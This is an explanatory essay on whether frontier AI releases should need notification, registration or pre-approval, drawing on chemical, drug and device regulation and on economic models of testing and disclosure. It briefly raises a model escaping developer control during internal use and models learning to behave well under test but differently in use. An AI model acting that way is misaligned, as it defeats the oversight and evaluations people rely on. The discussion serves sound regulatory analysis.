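# Notification versus pre-approval for releasing advanced AI systems

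## What notification, registration and pre-approval require

Governments can require notification, registration or pre-approval before a new product reaches the public. Under notification, a company tells an authority about the product and may then release it unless the authority intervenes. Under registration, the company must file prescribed information before release, but usually need not wait for a decision on whether the product is safe. Under pre-approval, which lawyers also call licensing or approval regulation, the company cannot legally release the product until the authority approves it. Governments have used such rules for decades on drugs, aircraft, medical devices and industrial chemicals.

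The debate about extending these requirements to artificial intelligence is mostly about frontier models, meaning general-purpose AI models at or near the most capable level of their time. The worry is that such a model might give real help with weapons or large cyberattacks, or escape its developer's control. Guha, Lawrence and colleagues (2024), in *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem*, count registration and licensing among the four dominant American proposals for regulating AI, along with disclosure and auditing. The US government has so far avoided licensing. According to a paper from the Hoover Institution, an executive order of June 2026 set up a voluntary scheme for sharing models with federal evaluators and ruled out any reading of the order as authority for mandatory licensing.

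### Four settings

Each of the three names is shorthand for several choices that a legislature can make separately. It has to decide what the company must file, and whether the company must produce new evidence or only hand over what it already has. It also has to decide what happens if the review period ends and the authority has not acted (the default), and which side must prove its case (the burden of proof). In their typical forms the designs look like this:

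| | Notification | Registration | Pre-approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the company files | The product's identity, its uses and what the company knows of its risks | A prescribed file with the same headings for everyone | Evidence of safety, on points the authority has specified |
| New evidence | Usually none | Depends on the list, which may include compulsory tests | Yes, from tests the authority accepts or helps to plan |
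| Default | Release | Release, once the file is complete | No release |
| Burden of proof | The authority must find grounds to object | The company must complete the file; the authority must show danger | The company must show safety |

The last two rows are easy to confuse. The default determines what happens if the authority does nothing, perhaps because it is short of staff. The burden of proof matters when officials review the product but find little evidence either way. The product can then be released if the authority has to show danger, but not if the company has to show safety.

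Registration schemes vary most in the information they give the authority (second row). *AI Model Registries* (McKernon, Glasser and colleagues, 2024) proposes a national register of frontier models that developers would have to join before deployment. Each entry would cover the model's size, training data, computing power, security measures and any evaluations the developer had run. Developers would mainly submit existing information, and would not need a licence or have to meet mandatory standards. The paper cites REACH, the European Union's chemicals law, as one precedent, but REACH can also require a company to carry out new tests.

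Official names are also a poor guide to what a system requires. Most medical devices of moderate risk in the United States go through what the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) calls premarket notification. Under the regulations that include FDA's *Misbranding by reference to premarket notification* (2012), a company may not market such a device until the agency issues an order declaring it substantially equivalent to one already on sale. The agency can therefore keep a device off the market by not issuing the order. Yet a company that describes the order as official approval breaks the law, because the agency has compared the device with an older one and has not certified it from scratch. *Food and Drug Regulation* (2024), from NTIA, part of the US Commerce Department, suggested this route as a possible model for AI systems of limited risk but warned that it could slow development.

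An approval requirement can work like a notification requirement if a product can go on sale unless the regulator objects in time. The American drug law of 1938 required companies to submit evidence of safety to gain approval, but *Certified Safe* (2024), a proposal for approving frontier models, points out that it gave the FDA only 60 days to refuse. If the FDA did not object by then, the company could sell the drug.

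### What an evaluation measures, and at what moment

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether a model can do a specified harmful thing or help a person do it. Testers break the harm into tasks they can score. They have the model attempt these tasks, often with tools and preferably without the safeguards that would make it refuse, since a refusal can hide an ability. They then compare the result with a baseline, such as what people can do with a search engine.

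Tests of a model's dangerous capabilities need to compare its help with what people can already find without it. In 2023, students without scientific training on a course at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) spent an hour asking chatbots for help in causing a pandemic, and the chatbots proposed four candidate pathogens and gave advice on obtaining them. Guha and colleagues found substantially similar pointers by browsing Wikipedia. The exercise alone could not show how much the chatbots had added to what was already available. Today's models are far stronger, but testing them still requires this comparison. A high test score shows that a model has the ability, whereas a low one may only mean that the testers failed to draw it out.

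The timing of the test also matters. Training is the long computation that produces a model, in the form of a file of numbers called the weights. Internal use begins when the developer's own staff put the model to work, for instance on writing software. Release comes when outsiders get access, either through the developer's servers or by downloading the weights. A rule that applies only at release does not address dangers that arise earlier. *Certified Safe* stresses theft, because someone who copies the weights before release is in effect in the same position as if they had trained the model. A model that could evade its developer's control would also first have the chance to do so during internal use. For such reasons the proposal puts its first checkpoint before training, and it lists unsanctioned internal deployment among the main problems of enforcement. However, a checkpoint before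 training has to rely on forecasts of what the model will be able to do, because there is nothing to test yet.

### One model under three designs

Suppose a company finishes training a frontier model on 1 March and plans to sell access to it from 1 June. The model can find and exploit flaws in the software that controls electricity grids far better than any earlier model. Nobody knows this because the company has run only one short cyber test, which gave the model no tools and a single attempt at each task. The model did badly on that test, but it would do very well with tools and several days.

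Under notification with a 90-day review period, the company sends its notice on 3 March, naming the model, describing its intended uses and enclosing the poor score. Officials read the notice and may ask questions. If they have the power to object, they need grounds, and the only score they have is reassuring. The model goes on sale on 1 June. The authority knows that the model exists, who made it and what the company knew when it filed. The outcome depends on which tests the company chose to run. If it had run the longer test, a duty to hand over everything in its possession would have given officials the result weeks before the release.

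Now suppose the law prescribes what the file must contain, including the result of a cyber test that lasts several days and gives the model tools. The company has to run the test, the model does alarmingly well, and the result goes into the file. An official checks that every heading has something under it and issues a registration number, and the model can still go on sale on 1 June. The authority then holds evidence of the danger, though quite possibly nobody there has read it. The company has certainly read it, which may matter more, because it now has to decide whether to go ahead with the result on record. If the compulsory tests had covered only biology and chemistry, the grid problem would have stayed hidden even though the file was complete. Under a register of the kind that McKernon and colleagues propose, which collects existing information, the authority would have had only the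 one poor score.

*Certified Safe* describes a form of pre-approval based on aircraft certification, which would start well before 1 March. Officials must first authorise the training run, based on a timeline, estimates of how the model's abilities will grow, and security checks. During training, officials and the company draw up the conditions for legal release, and the company plans an experiment to meet each one. After training, the company runs the experiments and the regulator verifies them. If the model passes, the regulator issues a "model deployment card" that sets out how the company may deploy it. If the plan includes the long cyber test, officials see the result before release and can refuse approval or require safeguards. The regulator must reach a decision on the results of every planned test before the model is released, even if this delays release beyond 1 June.

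The regulator may still be wrong. If neither side thought to test the model on electricity grids, the regulator approves it in good faith and the dangerous capability reaches the public with an official certificate. In all three versions, the danger came to light only when a rule or a choice led somebody to run the right test. The default determined whether officials had to act on the result before the public got access.

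### Three chemical systems

Chemical regulation offers the longest record of different designs applied to the same sort of product, because the United States and Europe chose different designs and kept them for decades. A weaker reason to study chemicals is that the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) ranked first by a wide margin when Anderson-Samways, Delaney and colleagues (2024), in *AI-relevant regulatory precedents*, searched all US federal agencies for case studies that might inform AI regulation. They scored agencies on criteria including expertise, enforcement against large companies and attention to uncertain risks, but did not mean the ranking as an endorsement. The ranking also covers the whole agency, much of whose work concerns air pollution and other matters.

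Under the American Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976, or TSCA, a company must send EPA a premanufacture notice at least 90 days before making or importing a new chemical. The notice covers the chemical's identity, volume, uses and likely exposure, along with what EPA lists as "existing available test data". Under the U.S. Code the company must report what it knows or can reasonably ascertain, but filing a notice does not in itself oblige it to test anything. *Chemical Regulation* (2005), from GAO, the office that audits federal programmes for Congress, found that companies generally lack data on health and ecological effects when they file. For the first forty years, if EPA took no action, production could begin when the period ran out. In 2016 Congress changed the default to that of pre-approval, though the filing is still a notice in name and in the evidence it requires. EPA's *Updates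 to New Chemicals Regulations Under the Toxic Substances Control Act (TSCA)* (2024) explains that the agency must now make one of five determinations about the risk before manufacture can begin. If EPA misses its deadline, the company gets its fee back but still cannot start. The campaign coalition SCHF (Safer Chemicals, Healthy Families) described the change as the end of an "ironclad deadline". If EPA finds the information insufficient, it must issue an order that prohibits or limits the chemical as far as necessary to protect against unreasonable risk.

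Europe, by contrast, required evidence from the start. *Council Directive 79/831/EEC* (1979) covered substances that were not yet on the market on 18 September 1981. The manufacturer or importer had to submit a technical dossier at least 45 days before sale, with the results of a fixed list of studies. The European Commission's *Annexes to COM(1976)433* (1976) had already called this list the "base set", a name still in use. *Council Directive 92/32/EEC* (1992) lengthened the wait to 60 days for a full dossier and tied further testing to the quantity sold. At 10 tonnes a year the authority could demand more studies, at 100 tonnes it normally had to, and at 1,000 it drew up another programme of tests. The authority also had to assess the risks itself, but the 60-day limit applied to its check that the dossier followed the rules. If the company heard nothing in that time, it could start selling.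 European law called this procedure notification, but it was registration by the definitions used above. REACH replaced it in 2008.

The two systems also differed in timing. TSCA requires notice before a company manufactures a substance, while the European directives tied notification to the company supplying it to someone else. The American authority therefore learned of a substance earlier, while the European one received more information about it. The choice between a checkpoint before an AI model's training and one before its release is similar.

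The European Union's *Regulation (EC) No 1907/2006 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2006), known as REACH, extended the duty to submit a data dossier from new chemical substances to old ones. The duty starts at one tonne of a substance a year per company, under an article headed "No data, no market". More data is required at 10, 100 and 1,000 tonnes. At the two upper levels, a company may submit proposals for some of the longer studies instead of results, so a complete file can still lack results from the most searching tests. In the text as it stood in 2011, the European Chemicals Agency had three weeks to check that a new registration was complete. The check did not cover the quality or adequacy of the data, and a company that heard nothing within the three weeks could start making or importing the substance.

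Registration under REACH is a light check that covers nearly all chemicals. GAO's *Chemical Regulation* (2007) describes two further procedures, authorisation and restriction. Authorisation is pre-approval for a list of chemicals of very high concern. A company must show that it can adequately control the risk or, failing that, that the social and economic benefits of a use outweigh the risk and no suitable alternative exists. Restriction lets the authorities limit or ban any chemical that poses unacceptable risks, whether or not it is on that list.

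### How far a model resembles a chemical

In both chemical and AI regulation, the company knows its product better than the authority does, and officials depend on the information submitted to them. They also need an easy way to identify the products worth attention. Chemical law uses tonnage as a proxy for exposure, and AI proposals commonly use training computation as a proxy for capability. Both measures are imprecise. A few kilograms of a potent poison can matter more than a thousand tonnes of a fairly harmless substance, and *Certified Safe* lists the possible failure of a computation threshold among the five main challenges to its scheme.

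The first weakness in the comparison with chemicals is that an AI system can change without becoming a new product. A molecule tested in 1985 is the same molecule today, and the registrant must update the file if the substance's composition changes. An AI product can change every few weeks as its developer retrains it, connects it to new tools or removes a restriction, sometimes without any change to the model's weights. McKernon and colleagues try to address this by grouping models into families and having developers confirm or correct their entries twice a year. Even so, an evaluation result applies to a particular version in a particular set-up.

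Chemical regulators could also write the base set because toxicologists had agreed on how to measure properties such as acute toxicity, and European law set the methods and the standards of laboratory practice. AI has many evaluations but much less agreement about which should count. Stanford HAI's *The AI Regulatory Alignment Problem*, a summary of work by Guha and colleagues, estimated that the standards and institutions for licensing would take months, if not years, to establish. REACH gave companies up to eleven years to register substances already in use. *Certified Safe* reported in 2024 that the computation used to train leading models was growing more than fourfold each year. At that pace, a list of tests could be out of date before a legislature finished adopting it.

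An AI regulator would have far fewer products to review than a chemical regulator. GAO reported that EPA had reviewed more than 45,000 new chemicals by 2007, which left little time for each. Only a few companies can afford to train a frontier model, so a regulator could spend months on each model, as regulators do with aircraft. This is probably the strongest reason to doubt that AI review would simply repeat the troubles of chemical review.

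The ease of copying AI models favors pre-approval. Chemicals are manufactured tonne by tonne, so the law can require more tests as sales grow, and an authority can halt production if it learns of harm. A medicine containing a toxic solvent killed more than 100 people in the United States in 1937, but the FDA sent out nearly all its inspectors and chemists and recovered the 234 gallons that remained. A developer that keeps a model on its own servers can likewise withdraw it by switching off access. Once the developer publishes the weights, anyone may hold a perfect copy, and inspectors cannot collect them all. The nearest chemical equivalents are substances that persist in the environment and build up in living things, and Europe required permission for continued use of those on its list of substances of very high concern.

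## What economic theory says about testing and disclosure

In the electricity grid example, only the long cyber test could reveal the danger. Economists have modelled when a company will choose to run such a test and when it will disclose the result. Their conclusions are deduced from assumptions about what companies know and want, several of which hold poorly for AI. The models can show the direction of a rule's effect on a developer, but not its size.

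### When buyers treat silence as bad news

The most optimistic result is that a law against lying is enough to make sellers reveal quality, so a duty to disclose adds nothing. Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, considered a monopolist selling closed boxes that can hold anything from zero to 100 apples. The seller knows the number. He may leave the box unlabelled or write something vague, such as "at least six", but he may not lie. A seller with 100 apples will say so to get the best price. Buyers can then work out that an unlabelled box holds at most 99, which gives a seller with 99 apples a reason to label the box too. The same reasoning applies to each lower number, down to the empty box. Buyers end up assuming that an unlabelled box contains nothing and that "at least six" means exactly six. Economists call this unravelling.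 Paul Milgrom published a similar argument in the same year.

If unravelling worked for AI, developers with safe models would publish their test results and everyone would assume the worst about the rest. It needs these conditions:

- The seller already knows the quality of the product, and buyers know that the seller knows.
- The seller cannot lie, and checking a statement after the sale costs nothing. Anyone can count the oranges in a box, to use another of Grossman's examples, but nobody can easily check a doctor's claim to be the best ulcer doctor in the world.
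- Explaining the information to the buyer costs nothing.
- Buyers assume the worst about anything the seller leaves out.
- Buyers pay less for a product of lower quality.

Frontier AI does not meet most of the conditions under which economic theory predicts that sellers will voluntarily disclose quality. A developer often does not know what its model can do until it has paid for a long test. A general claim that a model is safe is also hard to verify, although a score on a named test is easier to check.

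The condition about price is probably the most problematic, because the harm from a dangerous capability falls mainly on strangers. A customer who wants help with software has little reason to pay less for a model that could also help someone attack a power grid. The customer may even pay more, since the same skill finds flaws that need repair. The developer therefore loses little in the market by withholding test results. An authority can penalize silence instead by treating a missing result as a bad one and refusing release, which is roughly what happens when the company bears the burden of proof.

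### Why a duty to disclose can discourage testing

*Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks* (Polinsky and Shavell, 2010) drops the assumption that sellers already know how much harm their products do. In its model, companies must pay to find out, and some can do so more cheaply than others. If disclosure is voluntary, companies publish good results and withhold bad ones. Buyers think less of a company that publishes nothing, but they do not assume the worst, because they cannot tell companies that are withholding bad results from those that never tested.

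A duty to disclose test results stops a company from hiding bad ones, which removes part of its reason to test. Under the duty, a test is worth E[π(h)] − π(E[h]) to the company, where h is the harm, π(h) is the profit when buyers know the harm, and E is the average over the possible values of h. This is the average profit when buyers learn the truth minus the profit when they assume the harm is average. Without the duty, a test is worth more because a company can earn more by hiding a bad result than by admitting it, and because a company that has not tested earns less when buyers suspect it of hiding something.

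Some companies will test only if they can withhold the results. A duty to disclose therefore makes every result public but reduces the number of tests. Polinsky and Shavell prove that either mandatory or voluntary disclosure can be better for society, and they find no simple condition that determines which.

They credit the observation, that people look for more information when they need not share it, to Joseph Farrell and to earlier work by Shavell. That earlier work, *Acquisition and Disclosure of Information Prior to Sale* (1994), concluded that mandatory disclosure is desirable for sellers, who would otherwise spend too much on finding things out, but that buyers might need the freedom to keep quiet. However, *Disclosure Rules in Contract Law* (Bar-Gill and Porat, 2017) points out that the result for sellers assumes both sides start equally informed. If the seller knows more even before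 investigating, mandatory disclosure no longer gives the ideal outcome. An AI developer is surely in that position, having watched the model through months of training.

A duty to disclose whatever information a company has can discourage it from testing. Polinsky and Shavell note that this drawback would disappear if the government could perfectly regulate the testing itself, but real testing rules are partial. American bicycle makers, for example, must test brakes for a rider of 150 pounds but not for a heavier one. Mattress makers must test resistance to a flame for 30 minutes but need not check whether the smoke is toxic. A registration scheme with compulsory tests would likewise leave AI developers reluctant to run other tests that might reveal problems.

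The legal scholar Wendy Wagner goes further in *Commons Ignorance* (2004), arguing that law can reward ignorance. Under American environmental law, officials often need evidence of harm before they can restrict a product or prosecute a polluter, and the company is usually best placed to produce that evidence. A company that studies its product carefully may therefore give officials a case against it that they might not have had if it had done no studies.

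Wagner builds on work by Mary Lyndon, who explained why the market does not correct this. Safety research is expensive and seldom conclusive, and customers cannot easily check or compare what companies say about safety. Bad results also hurt a product more than good results help it. A clean animal study shows only that a substance did not cause certain kinds of harm in one setting, while a finding of cancer stays associated with the product even if it may not apply to humans. The same asymmetry exists between high and low scores on AI evaluations.

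Wagner's evidence includes A.H. Robins, which made the Dalkon Shield contraceptive. A Kansas court found that the company had commissioned studies and then dropped or concealed them when the results were unfavourable. Wagner's argument seems to fit AI better than Polinsky and Shavell's model does, because it concerns harm to the public at large, and regulators and courts, rather than disappointed customers, penalise companies for unfavourable results.

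### A worked example

Some invented figures show how these incentives add up. Suppose releasing a model is worth 100 to its developer and a test for one dangerous capability costs 2. There is a 10% chance that the model has the capability. If the developer finds it, fixing the problem costs 40. If nobody finds it before release, the developer's expected liability is 10.

| | Model is safe (90%) | Model is dangerous (10%) | Average |
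|---|---|---|---|
| Developer does not test | 100 | 90 | 99 |
| Developer tests, and fixes what it finds | 98 | 58 | 94 |

The developer does better by not testing. A duty to share existing data changes nothing, because there are no data to share.

Testing pays by itself only if the liability for an undiscovered danger exceeds 60, which is the repair cost of 40 plus 20, the cost of the test divided by the chance that it finds something. This assumes that testing and fixing remove the liability altogether. If the test catches the danger only half the time, the threshold rises to 80. It rises much more for rare dangers. If the danger has a 1% chance of being present, the liability would have to exceed 240 even with a perfect test. Developers therefore have the least reason to look for improbable dangers, even when those would be the worst.

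In this version the duty to share does no harm either, since the developer would not have tested anyway. It can do harm if a clean result has some market value. Suppose customers would pay an extra 4 for one. A developer that may withhold a bad result then averages 100.6 by testing and 99 by not testing, so it tests. If it must share a bad result and fix the problem, testing averages only 97.6, so it no longer tests, which is the effect Polinsky and Shavell describe.

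If testing is required, the developer must accept an average of 94, and the test reveals any danger. Whether the requirement is worthwhile depends on the harm to everyone, not on the developer's liability. If an undiscovered danger would do 1,000 of harm, testing and fixing cost an average of 6 and prevent an average of 100 in harm.

Liability for the full harm would lead a developer to test its model even if no rule required testing, but only if the developer expected to pay. A company cannot pay more than it owns, and victims may never learn which model an attacker used. Wagner (2022), in *When a Corporation's Deliberate Ignorance Causes Harm*, proposes changing liability law to require companies to investigate what they have deliberately left unexamined, as well as to disclose what they know.

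The example also assumes that a developer fixes any danger it finds, but registration may not require this. The developer would compare the repair cost of 40 with what it expects to pay if it releases the model with a documented danger. Courts may well punish that more harshly than ignorance, but if the expected payment is still below 40, the developer releases the model without the repair. Under pre-approval, the developer does not have that choice.

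### Approval as a reason to experiment

Carpenter and Ezell (2024), in *An FDA for AI?*, argue that approval regulation has much of its effect before the final decision. They define it as compulsory testing combined with a veto, where the regulator uses the test data to decide whether the company may proceed. Many rules have only one of these elements. President Biden's 2023 executive order, for instance, required developers to report certain test results but did not make permission to proceed depend on them.

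The combination matters because a regulator usually wants more evidence before release than the company would. A company that needs the regulator's consent therefore tests more and keeps closer to the methods the regulator prefers. In the figures above, the developer that would not pay 2 for the test would pay up to 96 if it could not sell an untested model. Carpenter and Ezell add that drug companies earn most from their newest products, so even a profitable company wants to be on good terms with the officials who will judge its next drug. This should apply at least as strongly to AI developers, because their models go out of date much faster than drugs.

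An incentive this strong can lead a company to investigate harm too much. In *Regulation and responsible innovation*, Figueroa, Guadalupi and Lemus (2026) model a company that divides fixed resources between developing a product and investigating its harms, so more investigation lowers the chance of success. They mention OpenAI, which promised 20% of its computing resources to a team working on long-term risks, did not deliver them, and later disbanded the team. If a company can earn nothing without evidence about harm, as under pre-approval, it devotes more resources to finding that evidence than an ideal planner would want. In the simple case where the chance of success rises in proportion to the resources put into development, their formula implies that the company puts half its resources into investigating harm, however large the harm is likely to be.

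By contrast, leaving all regulation until after release can remove a company's incentive to look for harms. Figueroa and colleagues work out which combination of fines, bans and investigation budgets would lead a regulator to make ideal decisions about products already on sale. Under that combination, the company does not investigate, because finding a harm brings either a fine or permission to sell at no profit. Competition makes each company investigate less than a monopolist would, especially when the market's winner is predictable, but total investigation can still rise because several companies are looking.

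Two assumptions make this model an uncertain guide to AI. The first is that whatever the company's investigation finds becomes public, so the company can't hide it. The second is that the chance of success doesn't make certain sudden jumps as spending grows. Figueroa and colleagues acknowledge that technologies with "emergent capabilities" may break this second assumption, in which case the same rule could lead to more than one stable outcome.

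*Regulation with Experimentation* (Henry, Loseto and Ottaviani, 2018) compares approval with liability and with the power to withdraw a product. In its model, evidence about whether the product is good arrives gradually, through costly experiments before release and through use afterward. An ideal planner would abandon the product if the estimated probability that it is good fell below one threshold during testing, release it if the probability rose above a second, and withdraw it if the probability fell below a third after release. An unregulated company that earns the same whether the product is good or harmful would release it at once and never withdraw it.

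Liability makes a harmful product less profitable, so the company withdraws it sooner. But liability also makes the whole project less attractive and can discourage the company from experimenting. A regulator's power to withdraw a product can make the company test for longer when testing is cheap, because a product that starts with a better record is likely to stay on sale longer. When approval is required, the regulator sets the standard for release, but the company still decides whether to keep testing or give up.

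The best policy therefore depends on how much of the benefit goes to people other than the company. If a good product would bring large benefits that the company cannot charge for, a strict standard may lead it to give up too early, so Henry and colleagues recommend lenient approval without liability. If the company captures nearly all the benefit, it tends to continue too long when prospects are poor. In that case, they recommend setting approval and withdrawal at the ideal thresholds and adding liability to discourage the company from continuing.

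Supporters of light AI regulation could reasonably use this argument, since AI may well bring benefits far beyond its developers' profits. But the argument depends on being able to withdraw the product, because in the model harm builds up while the product is on sale and stops when it is removed. A developer cannot withdraw published weights, and even a model on its own servers may be withdrawn too late to prevent a catastrophe that happens in a day. *Approval regulation and learning, with application to timing of merger control* (Ottaviani and Wickelgren, 2024) studies a related case, company mergers, where the authority learns more once the deal has gone through but undoing it is expensive. If withdrawal is impossible, the planner has to be more certain before release. A law could therefore sensibly require more evidence about a model whose weights the developer plans to publish than about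 one it will keep on its servers.

### Wrongful approval, wrongful delay and missing results

An authority that decides on release can approve a dangerous model or hold back a safe one. More testing makes wrongful approval less likely but delays every safe model. Suppose three more months of tests would deprive the public of 20 units of benefit, and a dangerous model would do 1,000 units of harm. If the tests are reliable, waiting is worthwhile when the chance of danger is above 2%. Nobody knows the chance for a new frontier model that precisely, so people who accept the same theory can still disagree about whether to wait.

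Officials may not give equal weight to approving a harmful product and to blocking or delaying a beneficial one. Figueroa and colleagues assume a regulator that cares more about consumers than about company profits, and find that it is too cautious. They cite the American ban on cyclamate sweeteners as possibly overcautious, but say that keeping thalidomide off the American market averted severe harm. Victims of a wrongful approval are also more likely to complain, because they can often be identified, whereas people who would have benefited from a delayed product seldom know it.

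When officials do not get to a file in time, the default determines whether they risk a wrongful approval or a wrongful delay.

Submitting only favorable test results leads to wrongful approval even when officials read everything they receive. Suppose a dangerous model has a 30% chance of passing a test on each attempt, and the attempts are independent. A developer that runs the test five times and submits the best result has an 83% chance of showing a pass. If it had to submit all five results, the chance that all of them were passes would be about one in 400.

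Carpenter and Ezell observe that standard theoretical models of approval assume the regulator can see every experiment. Drug regulation comes fairly close to this, because a drug needs official status as an investigational product before a company can study it in people, and clinics, funders and statisticians all know about the trial. Even so, many pivotal trials go unreported. Supervision weakens further once a drug is on sale. Companies promised 85 follow-up studies for drugs approved in 2008, and five years later they had completed 26.

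AI developers can run tests on their own computers without outsiders knowing. Polinsky and Shavell assume that the state can sometimes find out whether a company has information by issuing subpoenas and taking testimony under oath. These powers work less well if the developer keeps poor records. Agreeing on the list of tests in advance would help more, because officials would know which results ought to exist and could treat a missing one as bad news, much as Grossman's buyers treat an unlabelled box.

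### Where frontier AI differs from drugs

Carpenter and Ezell set out what makes approval workable for drugs and compare it with frontier AI. The main differences are these:

| What drug approval relies on | Frontier AI |
|---|---|
| A fixed product, usually one molecule | Retraining or new tools can change the risk after approval |
| A known company that can answer for the product | The company that deploys a model may not have built it, and may lack the access needed to test it |
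| Known harms, such as liver damage, with measurable frequencies | The worst harms have not happened, so there are no frequencies to measure |
| Tests that outsiders know about | Developers test in private and document the results unevenly |
| Development that is hard to hide | Large training runs need conspicuous amounts of computing power, but modified or foreign models may escape notice |

Carpenter and Ezell think the two most serious problems are enforcing the rules on testing and release and the lack of established indicators of catastrophic risk. Researchers running a drug trial can count cases of liver damage among thousands of patients, but AI testers have to think of a disaster before they can test for it. Carpenter and Ezell compare this with the stress tests that American financial supervisors ran before 2008, which did not include a severe enough fall in house prices. Unlike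 drugs, advanced models might also learn in training to behave well under test and differently in use.

These problems weaken the case for approval, but also the case for the alternatives. A register also misses dangers that nobody thought to test for, and liability does little to encourage a developer to look for a harm it cannot imagine. The enforcement problem is worse for approval, because a developer gains more by evading a rule that can stop a release than one that only requires a form. But Carpenter and Ezell suggest that having only a few frontier developers may help make approval feasible.

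Carpenter and Ezell leave open the possibility of approval regulation for AI. American drug regulation began in 1906 without a veto over most medicines and developed over decades alongside pharmacology and statistics. Regulators could similarly learn what to measure from registration and reporting rules for AI. But Carpenter and Ezell note that the most severe risks might materialise while regulators are still learning, and it could then be hard to recover.

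## How much safety information chemical filings contained

In theory, a company that only has to share existing data has little reason to produce any. This can be checked for chemicals, because researchers have counted what was in the notices and dossiers that companies sent to the authorities.

### The American notices

*The Information Content of Premanufacture Notices* (1983), by the Office of Technology Assessment, is the most detailed count of what American filings contained. The office, which advised Congress on science, examined 740 notices, 670 from the first two years of the programme, which began in July 1979, and 70 from June 1982. Staff checked each notice for 45 items. Eleven of these were toxicity tests from the European base set, so the study also shows how often American companies had voluntarily run tests that European companies had to run.

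Companies mostly supplied what the law named. More than 90% of notices gave the chemical's identity, expected production, uses, the number of workers exposed and the method of disposal. Only 67% described byproducts, although TSCA requires this too and EPA had accepted the notices as complete. Toxicity data, which companies had to send only if they had them, were much rarer:

| Information in the notice | Share of the 740 notices |
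|---|---|
| Any toxicity information | 53% |
| Short-term effects of swallowing the chemical | 43% |
| Eye irritation | 37% |
| Skin irritation | 33% |
| Damage to genetic material (mutagenicity) | 17% |
| Effects of repeated doses | 11% |
| Toxicity to fish | 9% |
| Toxicity to water fleas | 4% |

When Congress wrote the law, it singled out cancer, birth defects and mutations for special concern. Of the listed tests, only those for mutagenicity were directly relevant to these slow harms. The most common results concerned quick, obvious harms, which a company's own workers would probably have noticed soon.

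Filings for polymers, long-chain molecules that tend to be too large to have much biological effect, contained less toxicity data than those for other chemicals, while filings for consumer products contained more. The Office of Technology Assessment thought this was consistent with companies testing where it mattered. But about 40% of the non-polymers that companies planned to make in amounts above 10,000 kilograms a year had no toxicity data. Even among those intended for consumers, about 30% had none.

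The staff recorded whether a result was present but did not assess the quality of the study behind it. Eleven of the folders they worked from were empty, and EPA employees warned that records of telephone calls, in which companies sometimes supplied extra information, could go missing. When the staff rechecked one item in all 740 notices, they found they had recorded it wrongly in 3% of them. These problems make the exact percentages uncertain but probably do not explain why about half the notices had no toxicity data.

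Later figures are lower. GAO reported in 2005 that most notices contained no test data of any kind and that only about 15% contained health or safety tests, and it gave Congress the same figure in 2009. The drop may reflect how the figures were produced rather than companies disclosing less than they had in 1983. The earlier study counted individual items in the files, including results EPA had obtained by telephone, whereas GAO relayed an estimate by EPA.

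GAO attributed the lack of test data to cost. Some tests took more than a year or cost hundreds of thousands of dollars, and no rule required companies to run them. Many new chemicals were probably not worth that much to their makers. In nine of the early cases, EPA ordered more data before production could begin, and each time the company dropped the chemical rather than test it.

### Predictions from similar molecules

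EPA still had to assess each new chemical, normally within 90 days. Where it had no test results, its scientists used structure-activity analysis. They identified the parts of the molecule most likely to react with living tissue, then estimated its toxicity from test results for chemicals with similar parts. They could estimate physical properties the same way, such as whether a chemical would dissolve in water or build up in animals.

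This method can fail because very similar molecules can behave differently. The Office of Technology Assessment gave the example of two forms of acetylaminofluorene that differ only in the position of one small side chain, yet only one of them causes cancer. The method also cannot be applied when a structure is entirely new, though EPA officials said that the great majority of new chemicals were derivatives of known ones.

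EPA officials told GAO that their predictions were more likely to raise a false alarm than to miss a hazard. They based this on limited validation studies, and a comparison with European test results found that accuracy varied with the property predicted. Only about 20% of notices went on to a full review after the first screening, so the safety assessment for most new chemicals consisted largely of an estimate of toxicity and an estimate of exposure. The exposure estimate relied on the company's forecasts of production and use. If the company later made far more of the chemical or sold it for other purposes, it did not have to tell EPA unless the agency had issued a rule for that chemical.

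Prediction also depends on test data. EPA acknowledged that more of it would improve its predictive models, including data on chemicals that had turned out to be harmless. A system that collects few test results therefore has trouble improving the predictions it uses instead. An AI regulator that judged new AI models by their resemblance to earlier ones would face a similar problem, and its estimates would be least reliable for a model with a new kind of ability.

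### Chemicals already on the market

The premanufacture notice applied only to new chemicals. TSCA instructed EPA to compile an inventory of the chemicals already in commerce, which it published in 1979, and chemicals on the inventory needed no notice. About 62,000 chemicals were exempt from review in this way, which lawyers call grandfathering. Chemicals were listed because someone was making or importing them, whether or not they were safe.

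EPA could order tests on existing chemicals, but only after making certain legal findings about risk or exposure. By 2005, according to GAO, it had required tests for fewer than 200 of the 62,000 chemicals and had internally reviewed about 2%. When a company began making a new chemical after the review period, EPA added it to the inventory, and from then on the chemical was normally subject to the weaker rules for existing ones.

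Many chemicals that had long been in use had little public safety data. In 1998 EPA looked for publicly available data on 2,863 chemicals that companies made or imported in amounts above a million pounds a year. It checked six basic properties that governments had agreed were needed for a first assessment of toxicity and behaviour in the environment. Only 7% of the chemicals had data on all six, and 43% had none. EPA then asked companies to fill the gaps voluntarily. They agreed to provide data on most of these chemicals, but in 2009 GAO counted more than 200 high-volume chemicals for which no company had volunteered.

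A cut-off date may also change what companies do before it arrives. EPA received few notices when the programme started, and one explanation the Office of Technology Assessment considered was that companies had rushed chemicals into production to get them on the inventory. A law that covered only AI models released after a certain date would give developers a similar reason to rush releases.

REACH ended most of this exemption in Europe by requiring companies to register old substances in stages. The deadline for substances made in the largest quantities was 2010, and the last deadline, for those made in quantities of 1 to 100 tonnes a year, was May 2018. The European Chemicals Agency (ECHA) counted 32,515 registrations covering 10,708 substances for that last group alone.

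### What a European dossier had to contain

REACH sets cumulative data requirements at four tonnage levels, so a company making 1,000 tonnes of a chemical a year must meet all of them. These include some of the most demanding studies in toxicology, such as tests for birth defects in two animal species and a reproduction study that follows exposed animals over two generations.

Companies that register the same substance have to share data. They join a forum for that substance, where one company files the main dossier as lead registrant and the others file registrations that rely on it. This avoids repeating expensive animal tests, but it works only if they all make the same substance. *REACH Compliance* (Oertel, Maul and colleagues, 2017) checked a random sample and found that 98% of members' dossiers were in the right group for substances with one main constituent, but only 57% were for substances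 with several. Of the dossiers for substances with several main constituents, 24% were in the wrong group or did not adequately show what the substance was, and the rest were unclear.

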